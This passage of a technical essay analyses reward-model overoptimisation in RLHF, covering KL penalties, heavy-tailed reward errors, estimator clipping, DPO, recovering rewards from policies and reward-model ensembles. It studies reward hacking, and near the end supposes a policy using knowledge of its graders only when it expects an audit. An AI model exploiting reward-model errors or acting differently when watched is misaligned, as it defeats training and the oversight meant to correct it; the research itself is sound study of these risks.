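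$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad G_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\log d).$$

Here a and a′ set the early gains, and b and b′ set how quickly overoptimisation reduces them. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^{a′/b′ − 1} for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had smaller b and b′, so overoptimisation lowered their gold scores more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

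Best-of-n shows why KL divergence is a poor guide to which responses get scored. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows with n, yet every response that the reward model scores comes from the reference policy, and the divergence arises only from selecting which one to keep. In reinforcement learning, the policy that generates the responses changes too. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. They also point out that very small, well-targeted changes could alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

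In an experiment on the penalty, a 1.2-billion-parameter policy was trained against a reward model of the same size at several values of the penalty coefficient β. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, not on β. A higher β made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, and the gold score levelled off there too, much as if the run had been stopped early. At the same KL divergence, however, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one.

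If the proxy score is higher and the gold score is the same, the extra proxy score is all reward-model error. The penalised policies had apparently found more of that error without moving further from the reference, which is worrying for anyone who hopes the penalty hides the reward model's flaws.

One likely reason is that a penalty pushes the policy to find reward that requires little KL divergence, and errors in the reward model can supply it as well as real improvements can. Another is that a penalised policy settles at a given KL divergence and keeps training there, so the reward model keeps scoring its responses, whereas an unpenalised policy moves past that point. Early stopping ends the scoring, so it can give the same gold score as a KL penalty even though the reward model has scored a very different set of responses. Gao and colleagues didn't analyse which responses the reward model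 had scored, so both explanations remain inferences.

They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also discourages each update from moving far from the most recent policy. This slows the growth of KL divergence from the reference even when β is zero. This indirect effect seems to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

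More recent work suggests that the gold score isn't always a function of KL divergence alone. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed β, a β that shrinks during training, and reference resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference policy. The shrinking β did better than the fixed one, and resets did better than both. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a good region it has already found.

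Resets also raise the limit on how often rare responses can appear. Each round multiplies the probabilities by e^{r/β} again, so if every round reaches its optimum, four rounds at R/β = 5 end at the same policy as one round at R/β = 20. In the table above, that raises the frequency of the one-in-a-billion answer from 0.15 to 327,000 per million responses. A developer who reports only β, or only the KL divergence from the latest reference policy, omits the effect of earlier rounds.

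### Rewards without a ceiling

Everything so far has assumed that scores stay between 0 and R. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines scores without that bound. Its results depend on the tail of the score distribution, which is how quickly very high scores become rare among the reference policy's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

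"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then have a reference probability of one in a billion. A policy that gives them 1% of its samples raises its average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Scores above a million have a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸, but a policy needs only one such sample in 100,000 for the same 15-point gain, and its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Raising the threshold further gives the same gain with even rarer high-scoring samples and a smaller KL divergence, and this can continue indefinitely.

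The proof follows the same steps. The policy draws a share c/t of its samples from responses that score above t, which raises the average score by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the reference probability of a score above t. For a heavy-tailed distribution, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. The sum Z is also infinite in this case, so the formula for the optimal policy fails for every β.

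Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on KL divergence always limits the average score when scores are light-tailed. For example, if the probability of a score above t is e^{−t}, a one-in-a-billion response scores only about 21. If the policy gives that response in 1% of samples, the average score rises by 0.2 points, and the KL divergence is the same 0.15 nats.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" is the case where the reward model's error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed. A policy can then have an enormous proxy score and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while its responses are no better than the reference policy's. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues measured a fall in gold score,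 which doesn't fit this second case. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and true value are not independent in real reward models.

A real reward model's scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because a model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many scores, but they could still look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous.

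They then used gradients to search for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's text, but its log-probability under the chat model was −1,340. If a policy used it for 1% of its samples, the KL divergence would be 13.35 nats and the average score would rise by only about 0.02. Using the one-in-a-billion answer for 1% of samples would give a KL divergence of 0.15 nats.

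I find this the most reassuring result for the penalty, and it is also quite narrow.

The KL penalty is a good defence against gibberish but a much weaker one against fluent, unusual answers, because the reference model gives them much higher probabilities. The search also covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and used one reward model from 2023.

### The penalty that training actually applies

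Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence between a language model's policy and the reference policy, since that would mean adding up a term for every possible response. Developers estimate it from sampled responses, using the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. A few samples with extreme ratios can make the estimate very noisy, so developers often clip the log-ratio to between −τ and τ.

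Tang and colleagues show that clipping introduces a bias that more samples don't remove. The bias is largest when the policy often produces responses with extreme log-ratios, such as rare probes. The 1% probe has a log-ratio of 16, so clipping at τ = 5 reduces its penalty from 16β to 5β per sample.

Clipping can also remove the limit on how common an answer can become. When R/β = 10, the exact penalty holds the one-in-a-billion answer to 22 appearances in a million, because the penalty grows as the answer becomes more common and cancels the reward at that frequency. With τ = 5, the penalty stops growing at 5β, or R/2. Every further sample of the answer still earns a net R/2 while the alternatives earn about nothing, so the optimal policy gives it more than 99% of its samples. The policy would first have to sample the answer during training, which is unlikely at one in a billion. Tang and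 colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows from their clipped objective.

They also derive a rule for choosing τ that balances noise against bias. For 100,000 prompts with four responses each, at 95% confidence, the rule clips the most extreme 1.4% of log-ratios, which would probably include all of the 1% probes. The rule is sensible for getting a stable estimate, but it discounts the samples that matter most for coverage.

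Where the estimate enters the calculation matters too. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two estimators, each of which developers can subtract from the reward or add to the loss, which training minimises directly. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding it to the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so the run effectively trains without a KL penalty.

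GRPO adds a different KL estimator to the loss. For a token with ratio ρ = π_ref/π, the estimator is ρ − 1 − log ρ, and its gradient pushes the token's probability down with a weight of 1 − ρ. This weight never exceeds 1, however improbable the token was under the reference policy. For a one-token answer that has become ten million times more probable, the correct weight would be about 16. GRPO's penalty therefore behaves rather like one with a very low clipping threshold, and it restrains extreme departures from the reference policy far less than a correctly weighted penalty with the same β would.

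Shah and colleagues tested these variants by training Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The version with the correct gradient performed better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. GRPO's version was biased but stable. An answer checker supplied the rewards, so the experiments don't show how each variant would affect the way a policy explores a learned reward model.

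Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale training for long reasoning that succeeded without it, on the view that a large divergence is harmless if the reasoning improves. The paper treats the penalty as a last resort and favors correcting the reward instead, because the penalty limits how far the policy can move but doesn't fix the reward model's errors.

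### Overoptimisation without any scoring

Direct alignment methods such as DPO train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They replace the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref), which comes from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. The policy doesn't generate responses for scoring during training, so it doesn't probe anything in the sense of coverage.

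A policy trained without a separate reward model can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct methods and seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. As KL divergence grew, the quality of the summaries, as judged by GPT-4, usually rose and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. With weak penalties, the best summaries came only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. A fall in quality at high KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that a policy has explored a reward model.

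The cause seems to be that the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison in which A beat B and another in which B beat A. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy treats A and B alike. A policy that samples each of them half the time does this, but so does one that almost always samples C, which appears in neither comparison. Changing β doesn't favor either policy, because the loss contains only the log-ratios of A and B. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues saw all three methods move probability onto responses outside the data.

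## Does a KL-penalised policy conceal the reward model or record it?

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by e^{r(y)/β}. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and reward-model scores of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the optimal policy's probabilities are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.32 nats. At β = 5, the probabilities are 0.429, 0.315 and 0.256, and the divergence is 0.013 nats.

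A single response from the β = 5 policy gives an observer almost no information about the scores, because the reference policy gives the same response nearly as often. However, an observer who knows the three probabilities, β and the reference policy can calculate the exact differences between the scores.

### What one response gives away

Suppose an observer knows that a developer trained on one of several candidate reward models, but not which. Call the reward model M, the policy it produces π_M, and the average of the candidate policies π̄. The mutual information I(M; Y) is the number of nats that a response Y provides about M, on average. It equals the average KL divergence of π_M from π̄, which gives

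$$I(M;Y)=\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_M\|\bar\pi)\big]=\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_M\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;K.$$

The second equality follows from writing log(π_M/π_ref) as log(π_M/π̄) + log(π̄/π_ref) and averaging over reward models and responses. The subtracted term can't be negative, so if every candidate policy keeps to a KL budget of K, one response carries on average at most K nats of information about which reward model the developer used. For independent responses the log-ratios add, so n responses carry at most nK nats.

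Researchers have used this inequality to study agents with goals. In *InfoBot* (2019), an agent is penalised for departing from a default policy that isn't given the goal, so it uses information about the goal only where doing so increases reward by more than the penalty. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) and *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derive bounds of the same form. Replacing the goal with the reward model and the default policy with the reference policy gives the bound above. That substitution is an inference, since these papers are not about reward models.

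Some researchers deliberately train policies to conceal information. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) trains agents either to reveal their goals or to hide them, depending on the sign of an information term in the objective. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) considers an adversary who tries to infer hidden parts of an agent's situation from its actions. A KL penalty in RLHF also limits how much a policy's actions reveal, but only as a side effect.

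The bound can be exact. Suppose the developer used one of two equally likely reward models, one scoring response A higher and the other response B, and training on either moves a 50–50 reference policy to 90% for the higher-scoring response. The average of the two trained policies is then the reference policy, so one response gives the full 0.37 nats that the bound allows about which reward model was used. Identifying the reward model with certainty takes ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

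More often the bound is loose, because the penalty also counts changes that every candidate reward model would have caused. If they all favour polite answers, a policy can diverge by 5 nats just by becoming more polite, and this wouldn't show which of them trained it.

At 0.013 nats per response, an observer needs at least 54 responses before the bound allows one bit. With larger budgets, the bound soon stops being a useful limit. At K = 10, it would allow 7,000 responses, very few for a product with many users, to carry all the information in 100,000 binary labels (about 69,000 nats). The responses would carry much less in practice, but the bound doesn't show how much less.

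The argument also holds only if the reference policy would be the same whichever reward model the developer picked. This condition fails if developers reset the reference policy during training. The new reference policy has already learned from the reward model, so a small KL divergence from it no longer implies that the responses reveal little about the reward model. The condition fails less severely if the reference policy learned from example answers by the same raters. The bound then covers only what a response reveals beyond what the reference policy already reveals.

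### Can a single label stay private?

Differential privacy is a standard for how much an output may depend on any one record in a dataset. A randomised procedure F is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of outputs,

$$\Pr[F(D_1)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[F(D_2)\in S]+\delta.$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one record can make no output more than about 11% more probable.

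The usual way to guarantee differential privacy is to add noise. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, show that a KL-penalised policy already has the randomness this requires. The exponential mechanism, a well-known private procedure, picks output y with probability proportional to e^{εu(y)/(2Δu)}, where u(y) is how useful the output is and Δu is the most that one record can change u(y). The KL-penalised optimum has the same form except for the factor π_ref(y), which doesn't depend on the private data.

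Let Δr be the most that altering one training record can change any response's score. Altering a record changes e^{r(y)/β} by a factor of at most e^{Δr/β}, and the constant Z by at most the same factor. The probability of a response therefore changes by a factor of at most e^{2Δr/β}, so one sampled response is ε-differentially private with ε = 2Δr/β. If Δr is 0.01, ε is 0.02 at β = 1 and 0.004 at β = 5.

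This protection covers one response. For T responses, the simplest rule multiplies ε by T, so 1,000 responses at ε = 0.02 have a combined ε of 20. An altered record could then make some set of 1,000 responses 485 million times as probable, which is no meaningful protection. A tighter rule that Zhang and colleagues cite gives a combined ε of about 3.4 if one accepts a δ of one in 100,000, but an altered record could still make a set of responses up to 31 times as probable. Earlier methods add noise during learning, so the policy itself is private and can produce any number of responses. Zhang and colleagues accept weaker protection in return for leaving the algorithm and its performance unchanged.

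How small is Δr? One label can move the scores a long way if the raters compared few responses of that kind. For RLHF, Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features. They then bound the effect of changing one rater's choice, treating the prompts and responses as public:

$$\varepsilon=(2+2e^{2B})\,\frac{k\,d}{n\,\beta}.$$

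Here n is the number of comparisons, B limits the size of the weights, and k is larger when the comparisons cover some direction in feature space poorly. With 100,000 comparisons, β = 0.1, B = 1 and k = 1, ε is 0.17 for 100 features and 6.9 for 4,096 features, a plausible width for a language model's last layer. At 6.9, one label could change the probability of a response nearly a thousandfold in the worst case. Real policies may be far less sensitive, but the theorem can't guarantee that they are.

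Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the scores of poorly covered responses. The policy then rarely gives the responses whose scores depend most on a few labels, so a small δ in the guarantee can account for the sensitivity of those scores.

The theorem has other limits when applied to language models. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. If the trained policy's log-probability for some response can be off by as much as e, ε grows by 2e. Small errors on each token add up over a long answer, and a total of 5 nats would raise ε by 10. The guarantee also depends on random sampling, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that always gives its most probable answer. It applies only to single records, so ε for a rater who labelled 1,000 comparisons can be up to 1,000 times as large.

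Even a strong differential privacy guarantee would hide very little of the reward model. It protects what is specific to one record but doesn't limit what can be learned about patterns the records share. Changing one label in 100,000 may barely affect the reward model's scores, so a policy can reproduce those scores accurately and still reveal almost nothing about that label.

### Reading the scores back

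An observer who has both policies and β can recover the scores, up to an unknown constant for each prompt, by computing β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). In the example, the log-ratios at β = 1 are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are one apart, like the scores. At β = 5 they are −0.153, 0.047 and 0.247, and multiplying them by 5 restores the gaps of one. An observer who didn't know β could still recover the relative sizes of the gaps.

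Without the penalty, the optimal policy always answers C. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to that policy, but so do scores of 1, 0 and 2, or of 0, 0 and 1,000. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from behaviour, have known about this problem for decades. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that behaviour without such a penalty reveals very little about the reward, because it shows only which actions are best. With the KL penalty, the policy still gives lower-scoring responses, at frequencies that depend on exactly how much lower they score. The penalty therefore makes the scores recoverable, although developers adopted it to protect the quality of answers.

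An observer who can't read the probabilities has to estimate them by counting. With n sampled responses, the standard error of the estimated gap between B and C is approximately

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{\pi(B)}+\frac{1}{\pi(C)}\right)}.$$

This determines how many samples it takes to get the standard error down to 0.1:

| β | Probabilities of A, B and C | KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed |
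|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 1.61 | 14,700 |
| 0.4 | 0.015, 0.108, 0.877 | 1.13 | 170 |
| 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.32 | 530 |
| 5 | 0.429, 0.315, 0.256 | 0.013 | 17,700 |

Raising β from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of samples needed by 33. Most of that increase comes from β², which grows by a factor of 25, because converting a log-ratio to a score multiplies any error by β. The penalty slows recovery of the scores but doesn't prevent it, since 17,700 samples is not many for a computer.

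A very weak penalty also makes the gap between the scores hard to estimate. At β = 0.1 the policy gives B about seven times in 100,000, so B would appear about once in 14,700 samples. The formula is crude at such low counts, but the gap would still be hard to estimate. In this example the gap is easiest to estimate at a β of around 0.4, because a strong penalty keeps the policy close to its reference and a weak one makes it give the higher-scoring answer almost every time.

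Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar but much more general result. They use an entropy penalty, which is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. They show that the squared error of the reward recovered from n samples shrinks as a power of β²/n, so if β doubles, an observer needs four times as many samples for the same error. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, so no method can need substantially fewer samples in the worst case.

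The power depends on how many dimensions the situation has and how smoothly the reward varies across them. For a reward of smoothness 2 in ten dimensions, the power is 2/7, and halving the error takes 128 times as much data. Describing a piece of text takes far more than ten dimensions, although a reward model may depend on only a few of them. The theorem weights the error by how often the policy takes each action, so a reconstruction can have a small error by this measure and still be badly wrong about responses like B at β = 0.1.

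None of these sample sizes matter if the observer has the weights of both the policy and the reference policy. Two forward passes then give the log-ratio for any response, at any β, up to rounding error. The budget K limits how much an observer can learn from text, but not how much information the network contains. Releasing only text therefore protects a developer's secret reward model much better than a high β does.

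### Rewards over several steps

So far a response has been a single choice, but a language model picks one token at a time, and an assistant may take many turns before anything scores the conversation. Cao and colleagues prove a theorem for this case. Let s be the state, such as the text so far, and a the next action. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows, and γ is the discount factor, by which later rewards count for less. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal with v as the value of each state, meaning the expected future reward minus penalties:

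$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

Cao and colleagues state this for an entropy penalty, and dividing by π_ref adapts it to a KL penalty.

The policy determines the log-ratio but does not constrain v. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n values undetermined, one for each state.

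This matters less for ordinary RLHF. With γ = 1, summing the rewards over all the tokens of a response cancels the v terms, because each intermediate state's value is added once and subtracted once. The sum is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus the value at the prompt, which is the same unknown constant as before. An observer can therefore recover the score for the whole answer, up to that constant, but not how much each token contributed.

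Rewards are harder to infer from a policy trained on whole conversations, because the user's replies are partly random. The policy reveals which of its own messages it has learned to associate with higher reward, but not whether that reward comes directly from the message or from the reply the message tends to prompt.

A second policy can sometimes resolve this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies trained on the same reward determine that reward up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ in the right way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how to check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix built from the discount factors and transition probabilities.

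They also prove that no number of policies is enough if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the agent does. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores when the user is in a good mood, and nothing the assistant writes affects the user's mood. That part of the reward can't influence any choice, so no policy contains information about it.

### Policies that never reach the optimum

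Real training stops well before the exact optimum π\*. If it ends at another policy π̂, the formula returns the true score plus β log(π̂(y)/π\*(y)), apart from the constant. If training moved every log-ratio in the three-response example only halfway to its final value, an observer would rank the responses correctly but recover gaps of 0.5 instead of 1.

The error is worse for responses that training never sampled. Suppose C is so rare that the reward model never scores it, and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Training at β = 1 then lowers A's parameter by 0.5, raises B's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. An observer who applies the formula gets 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, although the reward model would have scored C at 2.

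A real network shares its parameters between responses, so C's probability would move with those of similar responses. The recovered score would then reflect how the network generalises. It might be a good guess, but it would not come from the reward model's score for C. Limits on coverage therefore also limit what can be recovered. The formula for the optimum does not show this because it assumes that training has taken every possible response into account.

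### Rebuilding rewards from language models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to reconstruct a reward from Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Each model had been trained with PPO and a KL penalty, using a toxicity classifier as the reward model. They then fitted a new reward model, a single linear layer on a frozen network, to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin. On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the reconstructed reward classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, although the paper's abstract gives "up to 85%". After a poor RLHF run, accuracy for the smaller model fell to chance, about 50%.

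These figures probably overstate how much information about the reward the policies contained. The method is supposed to compare what a model writes before and after RLHF, but the researchers used toxic samples for "before" and non-toxic samples for "after". A linear layer trained on examples sorted that way could learn to detect toxicity even if RLHF had changed nothing.

The results for the larger model support the same conclusion. RLHF hardly affected this model. On a standard set of prompts, its probability of producing toxic text fell from 23.65% to 22.16%, while the smaller model's fell from 12.38% to 6.71%. Yet the reconstruction worked better for the larger model, most likely because a larger network provides better features for classifying text. If the reconstruction depended mainly on what RLHF had changed, it should have worked worse for the larger model.

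Sorting sentences into two groups is also much easier than recovering their scores. In a simpler test on sentences that each described something with one adjective, the reconstructed reward had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the true one. In the main experiment, 60 rounds of fitting produced 60 different reward models for the smaller network. Eight of them classified toxicity about equally well but differed in how much they penalised toxic text and rewarded the rest. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as useful because a developer can choose among the candidates, but it limits what anyone can learn about the original reward model.

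*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to the theory. For each prompt, it takes one response from the trained policy and several from the model that policy started from, then trains a separate network to pick out the trained policy's response. The best possible network would score each response by log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. If the policy is optimal for the KL-penalised objective, this score equals the reward divided by β, up to a constant, so the method can recover a reward from samples alone, without computing either model's probabilities.

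Across three kinds of reward hacking, including a bias towards long answers and excessive refusals, the reconstructed rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher. Beigi and colleagues then trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards, and these won between 48% and 52% of head-to-head comparisons with the original policies.

This is the best evidence that policies in practice record a good deal of their reward models, including their flaws. A correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards could lead to the same policy, and aim only to find one that explains the change in behaviour. Samples from the two models also can't show how the original reward model would have scored answers that neither gives. Within those limits, the record is useful for oversight because an auditor with no access to the reward model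 can rebuild an approximation of it and look for features that earn undeserved reward.

### What the policy itself can use

An outsider can reconstruct the reward model's scores from the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy, but this is little evidence that the policy has access to those scores. When the policy writes an answer, it computes only its own probabilities, which don't determine how probable the answer was under the reference policy.

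The clearest illustration comes from Razin and colleagues, who trained Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, on pairs of routes through a graph. One route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start, and the other was not. They then scored routes on new graphs with β log(π/π_ref), which ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time. But the model never generated a valid route itself, even for the graphs it had trained on.

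The ceiling on probability ratios explains how a policy can both record the reward model and conceal it. If training makes a valid route 148 times as probable, its log-ratio is 5, and anyone with the networks from before and after training can compute this and learn something about which routes are valid. But if the route started at one in a trillion, the policy will still practically never give it, so the policy's output alone reveals almost nothing about which routes are valid.

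Even for an outsider, these implicit scores are often poor. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same networks, with the same data and loss. On new examples from a general chat dataset, the ordinary reward models picked the preferred response 75.2% of the time and the implicit ones 64.6%. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses, the figures fell to 66.5% and 60.2%. On mathematics and code, which were further from the training data, the implicit reward models did better, scoring 72.0% against 62.1% for the ordinary ones.

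In a small controlled test, researchers trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement to answers that disagreed. When they reworded the answers, the ordinary models were right every time and the implicit ones only about 2% of the time. The implicit models failed because their scores depend on particular tokens. Making "yes" more probable at some position takes probability away from "certainly", even though the two mean the same. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of the answer, which is similar for both words.

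All of these models learned from fixed pairs of responses, as in DPO. A policy trained with reinforcement learning tries its own wordings and gets a score for each, so its log-ratios might follow meaning more closely. Razin and colleagues didn't test this.

A policy could still contain usable knowledge of its raters in some other form, such as the awareness of graders that Anthropic's researchers found in activations. The KL penalty is a weak limit on this knowledge because it penalises only the knowledge's effect on the policy's outputs. If the policy used the knowledge only when it expected an audit, the average penalty would be very small.

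## Do ensembles and uncertainty penalties hide a reward model's errors?

A KL penalty lowers the reward for a response that is improbable under the reference policy, whether or not the reward model scores it correctly. Ensembles and uncertainty penalties adjust the scores themselves. If five reward models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one model's mistake will usually get ordinary scores from the other four. A suitable rule for combining the scores can then remove most of the reward for exploiting that mistake.

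### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose k reward models give a response the scores r₁ to r_k. The usual ways to combine them are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty on the variance:

$$\bar r=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k r_i,\qquad r_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{var}}=\bar r-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

Researchers call the minimum worst-case optimisation and the variance-penalised score uncertainty-weighted optimisation. With five members and λ = 0.5, four responses might score as follows:

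| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.52 |
| B | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.2 | 1 | 2.92 |
| D | 5 from all five | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose A deserves a 1 but exploits a flaw in one member. The mean ranks A above B, so a policy trained on the mean would learn to exploit that flaw. The other two rules rank B above A, but the minimum also gives C the same score as A, although four of the five members score C highly. If D also deserves a 1 but exploits a flaw that all five members share, every rule gives it a 5.

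Suppose one member of a five-member ensemble overrates a response by u points and the others score it correctly. The mean rises by 0.2u, without limit, and the minimum doesn't rise at all. The variance-penalised score changes by 0.2u − 0.08u², which peaks at a gain of 0.125 when u = 1.25 and becomes a loss once u passes 2.5. With the variance penalty, then, a policy can gain a little from small errors in one member, but large ones lower its reward.

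The three rules turn out to be closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who shifts weight towards the members with the lowest scores and pays β per nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

A very large β penalises reweighting so heavily that the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the formula gives the minimum. The variance-penalised score with λ = 1/(2β) approximates the formula, and is exact if uncertainty about the score is normally distributed. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the policy's KL penalty.

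The approximation can be badly wrong. At β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the formula gives A a score of 1.22, while the variance-penalised score is 0.52, lower than any member's score. At β = 0.1, the formula gives 1.02 and the variance-penalised score is −11. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles, because a few members are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. However, small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

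### Ensembles that differ only in their random seeds

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of ensembles on language models. It followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and an ensemble of five much smaller reward models learned from the labels. In the main results, each member had 44 million parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. The members trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples.

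In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree about that much. They then ran best-of-n with n up to 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

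The ensembles worked less well with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, a KL penalty prevented overoptimisation only at β = 0.2, which reduced the policy's performance considerably.

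This is an excellent trade for a developer who cares about good answers, but it looks much worse as a limit on coverage. If the scores span one point, the e^{R/β} ceiling from the analysis of the KL penalty lets a response become at most 148 times as probable at β = 0.2. At β = 0.01 the ceiling is e^100, which is no limit in practice. This is an inference from the formula, because Coste and colleagues didn't measure which responses their reward models scored. But it suggests that an ensemble can protect the gold score while the developer removes the main restriction on what the policy explores.

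### What disagreement between reward models says about the policy

Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, looked for what makes ensemble members differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing summaries that stay true to their source.

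The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out examples. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time on both the Reddit and dialogue tasks.

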